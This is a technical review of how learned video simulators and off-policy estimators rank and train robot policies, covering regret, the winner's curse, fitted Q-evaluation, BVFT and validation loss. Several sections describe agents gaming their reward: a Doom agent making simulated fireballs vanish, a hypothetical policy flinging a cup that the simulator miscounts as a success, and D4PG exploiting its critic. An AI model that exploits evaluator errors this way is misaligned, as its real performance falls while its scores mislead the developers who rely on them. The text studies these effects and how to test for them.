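The best of the three policies scored lowest, because its error was about 6 points larger than the others' and the policies were only 3 points apart. Choosing the highest scorer would have lowered real success by 3 points, a modest loss. But *PrimeSim* argues that a model that underrates good policies is of limited use for choosing checkpoints, which is what developers most need it for.

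Kim and colleagues measured how often their method, RACE, ranks the best checkpoint first. RACE compares a checkpoint's predicted actions with recordings of successful attempts, without using a simulator. It ignores small deviations and gives less weight to everything after a large one. On the sets of 12 checkpoints described earlier, its average rank correlation with success was 0.83, but its first choice was the best checkpoint only 44% of the time. The best checkpoint was among its top three 75% of the time and among its top five 95%. A method that is unreliable for making the final choice can therefore still be very useful for drawing up a shortlist.

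A higher correlation doesn't guarantee a better first choice. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared the results of five policies in three conventional physics simulators with 1,115 real rollouts. It ranked the policies separately under changes to appearance, layout, instructions and objects. The same policy ranked first in simulation and in reality in 8 of 11 comparisons. The top policy in simulation was also the best in reality in one comparison with a rank correlation of only 0.2, but it came second in another where the correlation was 0.6. Some of the disagreements may be due to chance, because each policy had only five real rollouts per task and type of change.

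### Sensitivity to the simulator's settings

A reported correlation applies to one configuration of the simulator and its judge. Most video world models start each prediction from random noise and clean it up over several sampling steps. Fewer steps make the simulation faster but usually less accurate. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested how the number of steps affects policy evaluation. They ran three robot policies on 17 tasks in five world models and correlated simulated with real success rates across all policy-task pairs.

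Three of the five world models used standard image compression, which is trained only to reproduce images. Their correlations fell from between 0.49 and 0.57 with ten sampling steps to between 0.15 and 0.21 with two. The correlation went from 0.62 to 0.67 for the model whose compression was trained to make the next image easier to predict, and from 0.57 to 0.51 for the one whose compression was trained to reveal which action the robot had taken. Both of these changes were within the margin of error.

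A developer who reduced the number of steps to save computing time could therefore lose most of the simulator's value for comparing policies. The size of the loss depends on the model. RoboWorld and PrimeSim both use four steps, but their developers trained them to do so. The correlations also reflect differences between tasks as well as between policies, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking of the three policies changed.

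The correlation also depends on the judge and how it scores. Jeon and colleagues obtained their r of 0.989 with GPT-4o's progress scores. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it was 0.944. With success rates instead of progress scores, r was 0.901 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for Gemini. In the normal model, the error rises from 15% of the spread in real performance at 0.989 to 55% at 0.876. Letting GPT-4o use the wrist camera to judge success, instead of only to spot errors in the video, lowered the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.862.

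Jeon and colleagues reported all of these variants. If a developer tried many judges and settings on the same eight policies and kept the combination with the highest correlation, that correlation would itself be biased upward by the winner's curse.

### The case for coarse rankings

Defenders of learned simulators can reply that developers often need only a coarse ranking. Suppose 20 of 40 checkpoints succeed about 30% of the time and the other 20 about 60%. With a bias of 6.6 points, a cutoff halfway between the groups would misclassify fewer than one checkpoint on average. If the developer had planned to give every checkpoint 50 real trials, discarding the weaker half would save 1,000 trials, or about 68 hours of robot time.

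Real trials are also imprecise. Near 50% success, it takes about 58 real trials to reduce the standard error to 6.6 points, so a simulator with a bias of 6.6 points ranks policies about as well as 58 real trials of each. Researchers typically run 20 to 30. A simulator with a bias of 2.8 points would match about 300 trials per policy. Using a simulator can save a lot of human work. *GigaWorld-1* cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of it for 2,500 real rollouts.

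When policies are very similar, a wrong choice also matters little. In the example with 20 checkpoints, regret is 3.3 points, and choosing at random would raise it to only 5.6. This is a good reason not to worry about a single decision, but a weaker one if the developer makes dozens of such decisions in a row, since small missed improvements can add up.

Some uses of a simulator don't require ranking policies. The Veo researchers used theirs to predict which changes would harm one policy most. It correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would harm it most, then new backgrounds, then distracting objects. They also searched for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes. In one simulated rollout, a robot told to grab a block touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors on the keyboard. The researchers reproduced both behaviours with real robots and props. A developer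 can learn from such discoveries even if the simulator's success rates are inaccurate.

The case for using a simulator to rank policies coarsely is strong when the policies differ widely and nobody has optimised them against it. The comparison with 58 real trials no longer holds under heavier selection, because new real trials can correct a lucky score, whereas a simulator's bias remains however many new rollouts are run.

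### What a test of selection would include

A simulator can be accurate on ordinary policies and still be inaccurate on the ones a search finds. Suppose it gives the right score to eight policies with evenly spaced success rates from 30% to 86%. A search then adds a ninth policy that flings the cup at the plate. This policy succeeds 20% of the time but scores 90%, because the cup usually lands upright in the simulator. No test on the original eight could have revealed this error, which lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.43 and leads the developer to pick the worst of the nine policies.

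A study testing whether a simulator is reliable for selecting policies would therefore include the top-scoring policies from a search in that simulator. Researchers could generate many candidates, run real trials on the highest scorers and a random sample of the rest, and compare how much the simulator overestimates each group. Any extra overestimate among the high scorers would measure the effect of selection. Researchers should also compare the winner with the policy the developer would have chosen without the simulator, such as the last checkpoint. *PrimeSim* includes a limited check of this kind on a policy trained inside the simulator, but it again uses a physics simulator in place of real trials.

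The candidates should also be as similar to each other as those in the intended use. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) shows how to test whether error on recorded demonstrations predicts success among similar policies. If policies trained on more data both succeed more often and have lower error, the two will be correlated even if error doesn't predict which of two equally trained policies is better. The paper therefore subtracts each training budget's average from both measures and recalculates the correlation. It also simulates the correlation that training budget alone would produce. The same analysis would show whether a learned simulator can distinguish between policies with the same amount of training, or only between well-trained and poorly trained ones.

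Besides correlation, the results should include the regret, the overestimate of the winner's success rate, and how often the best policy makes the shortlist. Ma and colleagues also compare individual rollouts. Their benchmark pairs generated videos with real attempts from the same starting scene, and people check whether both succeed or both fail. This can reveal errors that average out in a policy's overall score, though a simulator that passes this test on existing policies could still be wrong about new ones.

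Researchers should fix the number of sampling steps, the judge and the scoring rules before they see the real results. They could run the first tests against a physics simulator, where thousands of reference trials are easy to run, and save real robots for the policies that the search selects.

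## Choosing policies and hyperparameters from logged data

A learned simulator is one of several ways to estimate a policy's value from data generated by other policies or people. Researchers call this task off-policy evaluation and worked on it long before video world models existed. They have also tested using these estimates to choose among dozens or hundreds of policies, usually with a physics simulator in place of reality.

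### One fixed log, many policies

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains a policy on a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. The result depends heavily on the hyperparameters, so developers train many policies with different settings and must then choose one. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a three-step procedure: train the policies, use the log to compute a score for each, and run the k highest scorers in the real environment. They measure the outcome by

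regret@k = (real value of the best policy overall) − (real value of the best policy among the top k)

Regret@1 is the regret used so far. In the earlier example of 100 policies, where regret@1 was 3.7 points, regret@5 would be about 1.1 points if the real trials correctly identify the best of the five.

Most papers on offline reinforcement learning choose hyperparameters by running the policies in the actual environment, according to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026). A developer who has only a log can't do this and may get worse results from the same algorithm.

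### Four ways to estimate a policy's value

Each entry in the log contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. β is the policy that generated the log, and π is the new policy.

The most direct method is to fit a dynamics model, p(s′, r | s, a), to the log and run π inside it. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, start each rollout from a recorded initial state and alternate between the policy and the model, as in a video simulator. Their states are short lists of numbers such as joint angles, and their model also predicts the reward. They estimate the policy's value as the average discounted reward over many rollouts. Both kinds of model have to extrapolate if π takes actions that are rare in the log.

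Fitted Q-evaluation skips the rollouts. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, describes it as a series of regressions. It starts with Q₀ = 0, and round h fits the function Q_h that minimises

sum over the log of [r + γQ_{h−1}(s′, π(s′)) − Q_h(s, a)]²

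Each round extends the estimate one step further into the future. After the last round, the policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the initial states s₀.

The problem is the term π(s′). The state s′ comes from the log, but π may choose an action there that β never took, such as flinging the cup. The network's value for that action is then an extrapolation, and the next regression uses it as a training target. If γ is 0.99 and the network overestimates the value of π's next action by 0.1 at every step, the final estimate is about 10 too high, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

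Importance weighting uses only rewards that really occurred. It gives more weight to recorded episodes that π would have been likely to produce:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/β(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T)/β(a_T | s_T)

Importance sampling estimates how well a new policy π would perform from episodes logged under another policy β. It multiplies each episode's total reward by a weight, then averages the results. The weight is the product, over all steps, of π's probability of taking the logged action divided by β's. The estimate is right on average if the developer knows β's probabilities and β has some chance of taking any action π might take. But multiplying many ratios makes the estimate extremely variable. Suppose each episode has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If β picks at random and π always picks the same action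 in a given situation, one episode in 1,024 matches π on average. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 38% chance of containing no match, which gives an estimate of zero. If the log contains one match and that episode succeeded, the estimated success rate is 102%.

When a developer compares many policies this way, the top score often goes to one whose few matching episodes happened to go well. This is sampling noise, as in a small batch of simulator rollouts, but the developer can't reduce it without recording more real data. Capping the weights or dividing by their sum makes the estimates less variable but introduces some bias. Other methods, including the DICE family, avoid the long product by learning the ratio of how often π and β visit each state and action, so they depend on how accurately they learn that ratio.

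Robot actions are continuous, so a policy that always gives the same command in the same state almost never matches a recorded action exactly. Zhang and colleagues added a little random noise to such policies to make the ratios computable. Robot developers also often don't know β's probabilities and have to estimate them from the log. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities in its tests and reports that this makes importance weighting more accurate.

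Doubly robust estimators combine weighting with a fitted Q-function, Q̂. For each recorded episode, they compute

V̂(s₀) + sum over t of γᵗ w_t [r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

and average the results. Here V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over π's actions in state s, and w_t is the product of the ratios up to step t. The first term is the ordinary fitted estimate, and the sum corrects it using its errors on recorded steps. The result is right on average if either the weights or Q̂ is correct. For a policy far from the data, both are likely to be poor. Paine and colleagues expect this to be common when policies control continuous movements from camera images.

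### What happened when researchers selected on these estimates

Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of several simulated tasks, including moving blocks with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a corridor. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value. The policies came from three algorithms. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Critic-regularised regression also copies them but favours those to which a learned Q-function, the critic, assigns high values. D4PG adjusts the policy to maximise the value the critic assigns, without trying to stay close to the recorded actions.

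The critics learned during training overestimated nearly every policy. They overestimated D4PG's policies the most, and on the humanoid tasks D4PG appeared to produce the best policies but actually produced the worst. This is a strong Goodhart effect, because D4PG searches for actions that the critic rates highly and the same critic then scores the resulting policy.

Re-estimating the values with fitted Q-evaluation greatly reduced the overestimates. For the two copying algorithms, the rank correlation between estimated and actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. But the new estimates for D4PG's policies were still far too high on the humanoid tasks. Fitted Q-evaluation used the same log as the original critic, and that log contained little information about the actions D4PG's policies chose. Algorithms that keep policies close to the data limit exploitation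 during training and also make selection easier.

The next year, *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common set of logs and policies for comparing estimators. The benchmark measures absolute error, rank correlation and regret@k (*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Zhang and colleagues used it to compare two kinds of dynamics model with the other estimators on nine tasks. A standard model predicts all parts of the next state at once and treats their random variations as independent. An autoregressive model predicts the parts one at a time, each given the ones before, so it can learn that two joint angles tend to vary together.

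The table shows normalised regret@5 on five of the tasks. Zero means the five highest-scoring policies included the best one, while a value near 1 means even the best of those five was very poor. One version of fitted Q-evaluation predicts the average future reward, and the other predicts its whole distribution.

| Method | Cart and pole | Cheetah run | Finger turn | Fish swim | Humanoid run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
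| Importance weighting | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Doubly robust | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Fitted Q, average | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Fitted Q, distribution | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Standard model | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Autoregressive model | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The autoregressive model had the lowest median regret across the nine tasks. The median was 0.54 for importance weighting and 0.30 for both the doubly robust method and the average version of fitted Q-evaluation. No method was reliable on every task. The autoregressive model did badly on turning an object with a finger, where fitted Q-evaluation with distributions did well. On the humanoid task, the doubly robust method used a Q-function whose shortlist had a regret of 0.99, and the weighted correction didn't improve on that. The autoregressive model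 had a regret of 0.32 on the same task, despite a rank correlation of 0.90.

More recent work on learned models uses similar tests. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) evaluates a world model on 15 of these logs, and *STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares a diffusion-based evaluator with fitted Q-evaluation, importance weighting and doubly robust estimates. Both report regret@1, a harder test than regret@5 because one overrated policy is enough to cause a bad choice.

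### The evaluator has hyperparameters too

Evaluators such as dynamics models and fitted Q-evaluation have hyperparameters too, so a developer who uses one to choose a policy's hyperparameters also needs a way to choose the evaluator's. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this "a chicken-and-egg situation."

Error on held-out data can sometimes help in choosing a dynamics model. Zhang and colleagues trained 96 dynamics models per task and found that those giving the highest probability to held-out data usually evaluated policies well. Among the less accurate models, however, this probability was a poor predictor of how well they evaluated policies.

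The natural held-out measure for a Q-function is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), but it can favour a wrong function over the true one. Suppose a robot grips a cup, which then slips half the time. At the next step, the robot receives a reward of 1 if it still holds the cup and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The true values are 0.5 for gripping, 1 for a held cup and 0 for a slipped one. Because the value after a grip is always 1 or 0, the true function has a squared error of 0.25 at the first step and zero at the second, an average of 0.125. A wrong function that also gives 0.5 to gripping, but 0.75 to a held cup and 0.25 to a slipped one, has a squared error of 0.0625 at both steps, so its average error is half that of the true function.

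The measure penalises the true function for randomness that no function could predict. Removing this penalty directly would require two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, and a log usually contains only one.

Zhang and Jiang's answer builds on an algorithm called BVFT, the batch value-function tournament, which Tengyang Xie and Jiang published in 2021. It compares candidate Q-functions in pairs:

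1. Round the outputs of candidates Q_i and Q_j, and put recorded steps in the same group if both functions give them the same rounded values.
2. Within each group, average the targets, meaning the reward plus the discounted value that Q_i gives to the next state.
3. Measure how far Q_i is from these averages.
4. Repeat with every other candidate as Q_j, and give Q_i its worst result as its score. The candidate with the lowest score wins.

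Averaging removes most of the randomness. In the cup example, the targets for all the grips average 0.5, so the true function now has no error. The wrong function is still off by 0.25 for both held and slipped cups. The grouping is safe whenever one of the two candidates is correct, because grouping steps with the same true value then loses no information. The correct function also does well against every other candidate.

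The original algorithm had one hyperparameter, the amount of rounding. If the rounding is too fine, every step has its own group and the method reverts to the flawed squared error. If it is too coarse, steps with different values end up in the same group. Both mistakes tend to increase the measured error, so Zhang and Jiang try several levels and keep the one with the lowest error. In some tests on Atari games, the method needed one-twentieth as much data as selection by fitted Q-evaluation.

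BVFT worked less well for continuous actions, which robots use, because the critics from training were often far from correct. Zhang and Jiang therefore fit several new Q-functions for each policy, using different evaluators and settings, and choose among them with a variant called BVFT-PE. This removes most of the manual tuning, but at least one candidate Q-function must be nearly correct and the log must cover the relevant actions. Miyaguchi derives other ways to choose the settings of fitted Q-evaluation, some with no hyperparameters of their own. The error bounds for these methods also get worse as the policy moves away from the logged data.

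### Newer ways to choose an evaluator

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replace the grouping with a simpler calculation called LSTD-Tournament. The score for Q_i is

largest over k of | average of Q_k(s, a) × [Q_i(s, a) − r − γQ_i(s′, π(s′))] |

For the true function, the bracketed term averages zero in every state, so its product with another function also averages zero, but its square would not. Halving the error in the method's guarantee takes 16 times as much data for BVFT, but only four times as much for LSTD-Tournament.

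Prediction error can be a misleading basis for choosing a dynamics model. Suppose a dropped cup rolls 10 cm left or right with equal probability. A correct model that samples the two outcomes with equal probability will be exactly right half the time and 20 cm off the other half, for an average squared error of 200 cm². A model that always predicts that the cup stays in the middle is wrong every time, but only by 10 cm, so its average is 100 cm². Choosing a learned simulator by its average frame error could similarly favour one that blurs possible outcomes together.

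Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply the bracket by the difference between two candidates, Q_i − Q_j, instead of by a single candidate. If Q_j is close to the truth, this difference is close to Q_i's own error, so the test gives the most weight to the states where Q_i is most wrong. A penalty stops bad comparison functions from dominating the score.

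On logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this reduced the average error in a policy's estimated value to 1.78, compared with 2.46 and 3.09 for two versions of LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for the squared error. On 220 harder cases based on Fu and colleagues' benchmark, the tournament methods were nearly tied, with average errors between 0.59 and 0.60 of the range of policy values in each environment, compared with 0.73 for the squared error.

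An error that large would make the estimated value almost useless for deciding whether to deploy a policy. Each method chose among 60 fitted Q-functions, so none could do better than the best of those 60. The effect on regret is less clear because the comparison measured errors in value, not in ranking.

### Is choosing easier than estimating?

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy requires at least as much data as estimating the policies' values, even though a developer who only wants the best policy doesn't need accurate values. They show that anyone with a reliable method for choosing could also use it to estimate values.

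A method for choosing between policies can also be used to estimate a policy's value. Suppose the unknown value lies between 0 and 100. We add a first step to the task, where one action ends the episode with a known reward of 50 and another starts the original task. We then use the method to choose between a policy that takes the 50 and one that continues with the original policy. If the method selects the second policy, the unknown value is probably above 50, so we raise the known reward to 75 and repeat the comparison. Seven such comparisons narrow the value to within one point. If choosing needed much less data than estimating, this procedure would estimate the value with less data than known lower bounds allow.

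For a task with A actions and H steps, choosing reliably among candidate policies can require on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, where ε is the acceptable regret. With two actions and 20 steps, A^(H−1) is more than 500,000. This applies to the hardest tasks, and many choices are easier. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, although estimating their value may still be hard. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that selection needs little more data than evaluation when evaluation is feasible. Fitted Q-evaluation is known to be feasible if the log covers every candidate's behaviour and the fitted function is flexible enough.

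Poor rankings also occur on ordinary data. The same researchers trained 90 policies on Atari logs with conservative Q-learning, varying the training time and how cautious the algorithm was, and fitted Q-evaluation ranked them poorly. Paine and colleagues' good results with two copying algorithms therefore don't guarantee a reliable ranking for other cautious methods. Some researchers supplement the log with a few real trials and use the results to decide which policy to test next.

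### Validation loss on a real robot arm

Robot demonstrations often contain no rewards, so developers commonly choose policies by their error on held-out demonstrations instead of by estimated value. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* compared this error with the results of 930 real rollouts of 82 checkpoints, in which a low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The study trained ACT and Diffusion Policy from scratch and fine-tuned the pretrained models SmolVLA and π0.5, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations. It trained some Diffusion Policy models on demonstrations trimmed to remove the idle period before the arm first moves.

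The table shows the rank correlation between success and the error in the policy's predicted actions. If the error were a useful measure, the correlation would be strongly negative. The middle column shows the correlation that the number of demonstrations alone would produce, and the last column shows the correlation among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations.

| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from number of demonstrations | Same number of demonstrations |
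|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The number of demonstrations accounts for the correlations in the first column. Among checkpoints with the same amount of data, none of the correlations differed reliably from zero. A moderate relationship could still exist, because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts and the study covered one task. But four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, even though their errors differed by only about 1%.

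Error predicted success less reliably across different kinds of policy. At 200 demonstrations, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often, and the one with the lowest error, untrimmed Diffusion Policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data. This is partly because the study measured error over different numbers of future steps for different policies. But SmolVLA and π0.5, which were measured over the same number of steps, had nearly equal errors and succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts, respectively.

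The main reason was that some policies never moved the arm, which happened in 96% of rollouts for untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% for SmolVLA. This failure can't be detected from held-out demonstrations, because the person always moved the arm eventually, and a policy that stays still matches the idle frames at the start. In a direct comparison, trimming those frames from Diffusion Policy's training data raised its success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70 but slightly worsened its held-out error. Among SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm did move, the correlation between error and success was −0.81, although some of that may again reflect the number of demonstrations.

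The training loss was even less suitable for choosing checkpoints of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. These policies learn to remove random noise added to demonstrations, and the loss measures how well they do this, not how accurate the final action is. On held-out demonstrations, the loss rose two- to fivefold during training while the error in the actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have selected the first one saved in every run.

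A value estimator fitted to the untrimmed demonstrations would probably miss the same failure. The demonstrations include no examples of an arm that stays still and fails, so the estimator could give a high value to waiting, even for a policy that would wait until time ran out.

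## What happens when policies are trained inside the simulator

The methods described so far score existing policies, whereas training uses the scores to produce new ones. Each update changes the policy to raise its simulated score, even if that leads to situations the simulator's training data never covered.

### Why training selects harder than ranking

*PrimeSim* and several other recent projects train policies with an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. One update works roughly as follows:

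1. Run the policy several times, say eight, from the same starting scene in the learned simulator. The policy's actions are partly random, so the rollouts differ.
2. Have a judge give each rollout a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the rollout's advantage.
4. Adjust the network so that actions from rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions from the others become less likely.

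Suppose the policy flings the cup at the plate in one of the eight rollouts, and the simulator wrongly shows it landing upright. If three other rollouts place the cup properly, all four successes have an advantage of 1, so the update encourages flinging as much as careful placing. If the other seven rollouts fail, the fling has an advantage of about 2.6. False successes therefore have the most influence in difficult scenes, where real successes are rare.

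Small errors can grow over many updates. Suppose placing an object carefully succeeds 60% of the time in both the simulator and reality, while flinging it succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator but only 20% in reality. At first, the policy flings the object in 2% of rollouts, and each update raises the odds of a fling by 5%.

| Updates | Rollouts with a fling | Simulated success | Real success |
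|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 60.6% | 59.2% |
| 40 | 13% | 63.8% | 55.0% |
| 80 | 50% | 75.1% | 39.9% |
| 160 | 98% | 89.4% | 20.8% |

A test with the starting policy would have shown the simulator to be accurate to within 1.4 points. After 160 updates, the policy almost always does the one thing the simulator gets wrong, although the simulator itself is no worse than before.

Training may go better than in the example, for two reasons. First, training also improves ordinary skills, so real-world success may rise for a while before it falls, or never fall. Second, this kind of training can only reinforce actions the policy sometimes tries, so a policy that starts by imitating good demonstrations and changes slowly may never fling a cup.

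### A game agent that made fireballs vanish

In an early and well-documented case, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent to play a scenario based on the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

The training data came from 10,000 recorded games played at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent then trained entirely inside this learned version of the game. Its policy had only 1,088 adjustable parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned to make the agent survive as long as possible.

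In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The researchers explain that such policies usually fail in reality because they visit states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. The agent could also read the prediction network's internal state, which they think made the network's errors easier to exploit.

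To make this harder, they raised the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Virtual score | Actual score | Virtual minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
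| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

An agent that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect virtual scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have survived without a clever trick, so the agent could learn nothing from training.

At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the agent did better in the real game than in training. Making the learned game even more random lowered the actual score. The best temperature could not have been found from the virtual scores alone, because they fall steadily down the table. A developer who relied on them would have chosen an agent that survives 193 steps in the real game over one that survives 1,092.

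### Training against one model or several

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, observed the same problem with simulated robots, including a swimmer, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A physics simulator stood in for the real world, and the learned model predicted joint positions and speeds instead of images. They repeatedly ran the policy in the physics simulator to collect data, fitted the model to all the data so far, and trained the policy inside the model until it stopped improving there.

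With a single learned model, the swimmer's predicted performance rose towards the end of each round of policy training while its performance in the physics simulator fell. Kurutach and colleagues point out that the usual protections against overfitting don't solve this. Testing a model on held-out data shows how well it predicts more data of the same kind, but policy training "steers the optimization exactly towards areas where data is scarce." They also tried stopping training when the policy no longer improved from a separate set of starting positions. This helped only partly, because the same model still scored the policy and made the same mistakes.

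They then trained an ensemble of networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights and seeing the data in a different order. At each step of a simulated rollout, a randomly chosen network predicted what happened next. Policies trained this way did better with 5, 10 or 20 networks than with one, and the improvement was largest for the robots whose movements were harder to model. Using the average or median prediction at each step worked less well. With a simulated cheetah, performance still dropped late in training.

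The ensemble helps when data are very scarce because each network's predictions then depend partly on its random starting weights, so a movement that exploits one network's error may fail in another. It does not protect against errors that all its members make, and, as noted earlier, separately trained models often share their errors.

Unlike a fixed simulator, their procedure also let the model learn from errors that the policy exploited, because the next round of data collection recorded what really happened.

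### Training that improved real performance

Most policies in recent robotics studies are vision-language-action models already trained on demonstrations. Several have improved substantially after further training in a learned simulator.

*PrimeSim* measured a policy's success both in its world model and in a physics simulator that stood in for reality. The policy had first learned ten simulated tasks from demonstrations, and the researchers then trained it for 200 GRPO updates in the world model. A separate image classifier detected success, and training never used the physics simulator.

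| Measured in | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 60.1% | 71.9% | 11.8 points |
| Physics simulator | 61.7% | 73.2% | 11.5 points |

The gains in the first and second rows differ by only 0.3 points, and the world model slightly underestimated the policy both before and after training. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the world model, the gain in the first row would be much larger than the gain in the second. Agreement this close is probably partly luck. With 300 rollouts, the number *PrimeSim* used to rank policies, each success rate would have a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points. The result therefore rules out severe exploitation but not a false gain of a few points.

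Other studies found improvements on physical robots. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trained a world model on existing robot datasets and about four hours of recordings in which a person used a robot arm to grasp, push and tumble objects with no set task. They used it to train policies for four new tasks, such as putting a spoon in a bowl, starting from three demonstrations of each. Average success on the real arm rose from 50.0% to 71.7%, with gains on all four tasks. With 120 trials before training and 120 after, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 10 to 34 points.

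Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their world model on four real tasks. The more accurate version had an extra stage of training that compared its rollouts with recorded ones. Training policies in this version raised their success rate by 20 points. Training them in the less accurate version still raised it by 8 points.

In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Success on a laptop task, which had the lowest initial rate, rose from 22% to 68%.

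These real-robot comparisons are good evidence that the training helped. They don't show how much of the improvement inside the simulator was false, because that also requires the simulated success rates. For example, a policy's success rate could rise by 20 points in reality and by 40 in the simulator.

### Choosing actions by their imagined rewards

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a higher imagined reward leads to a better action. The study used the simulator to decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate, rather than to train a policy inside it by reinforcement learning.

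Each starting situation had an existing sequence of up to eight commands, lasting at most 0.4 seconds, and four alternatives generated by a policy. A world model produced a video of each sequence, and a reward model scored the video. All five sequences were also run in a physics simulator, and the results were rated from 0 to 1 for progress, safety and other qualities.

In 384 test situations, choosing the sequence with the highest imagined reward replaced the existing sequence 310 times. In 219 of those cases (71%), the replacement was worse when executed. The average rating still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the good replacements helped more than the bad ones hurt. Only 23 of the 310 replacements met the study's definition of a serious overestimate, which required a high predicted score, a low actual score and a gap of at least 0.20 between them.

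The generated videos added little information. The reward model picked the best of the five sequences 33.1% of the time with them, and 30.0% of the time with only the starting image, the instruction and the commands. With recordings of what actually happened, its accuracy was 50.5%.

Kong and colleagues then added an auditor, a second model trained on pairs of imagined videos and actual executions to detect overestimated rewards. A new sequence replaced the existing one only if its predicted advantage was large and the auditor's risk estimate was low. Replacements fell from 310 to 111, and the share that made things worse fell to 53%.

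Policies trained on the existing sequences had an average success rate of 73.25% on 40 simulated tasks, compared with 74.23% when sequences were chosen by imagined reward alone and 76.25% when they were chosen with the auditor. These are averages over three training runs, and the roughly one-point gain from imagined reward alone could easily be due to chance. The auditor's benefit is clearer, but it requires training the auditor on thousands of actual executions.

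This use of a simulator limits the damage from its errors because the policy always imitates actions and observations from an actual execution. A false reward can lead to the choice of a poor example, but the policy can't learn from it to treat a vanished fireball as a success. Reinforcement learning inside the simulator has no such limit, though some methods reduce rewards that appear unreliable. HaWMPO, for example, does this when a generated video shows signs of error.

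### How long training lasts

Results probably differ partly because some policies are trained for longer than others. In the cup example, real success fell by 4 points over the first 40 updates and by another 34 points over the next 120. *PrimeSim* deliberately kept its training short, so its close agreement between simulated and actual success is weak evidence of what would happen after thousands of updates. The inevitability theorem described earlier suggests that almost any simulator ranks some policies in the wrong order, and longer training creates more chances to reach them.

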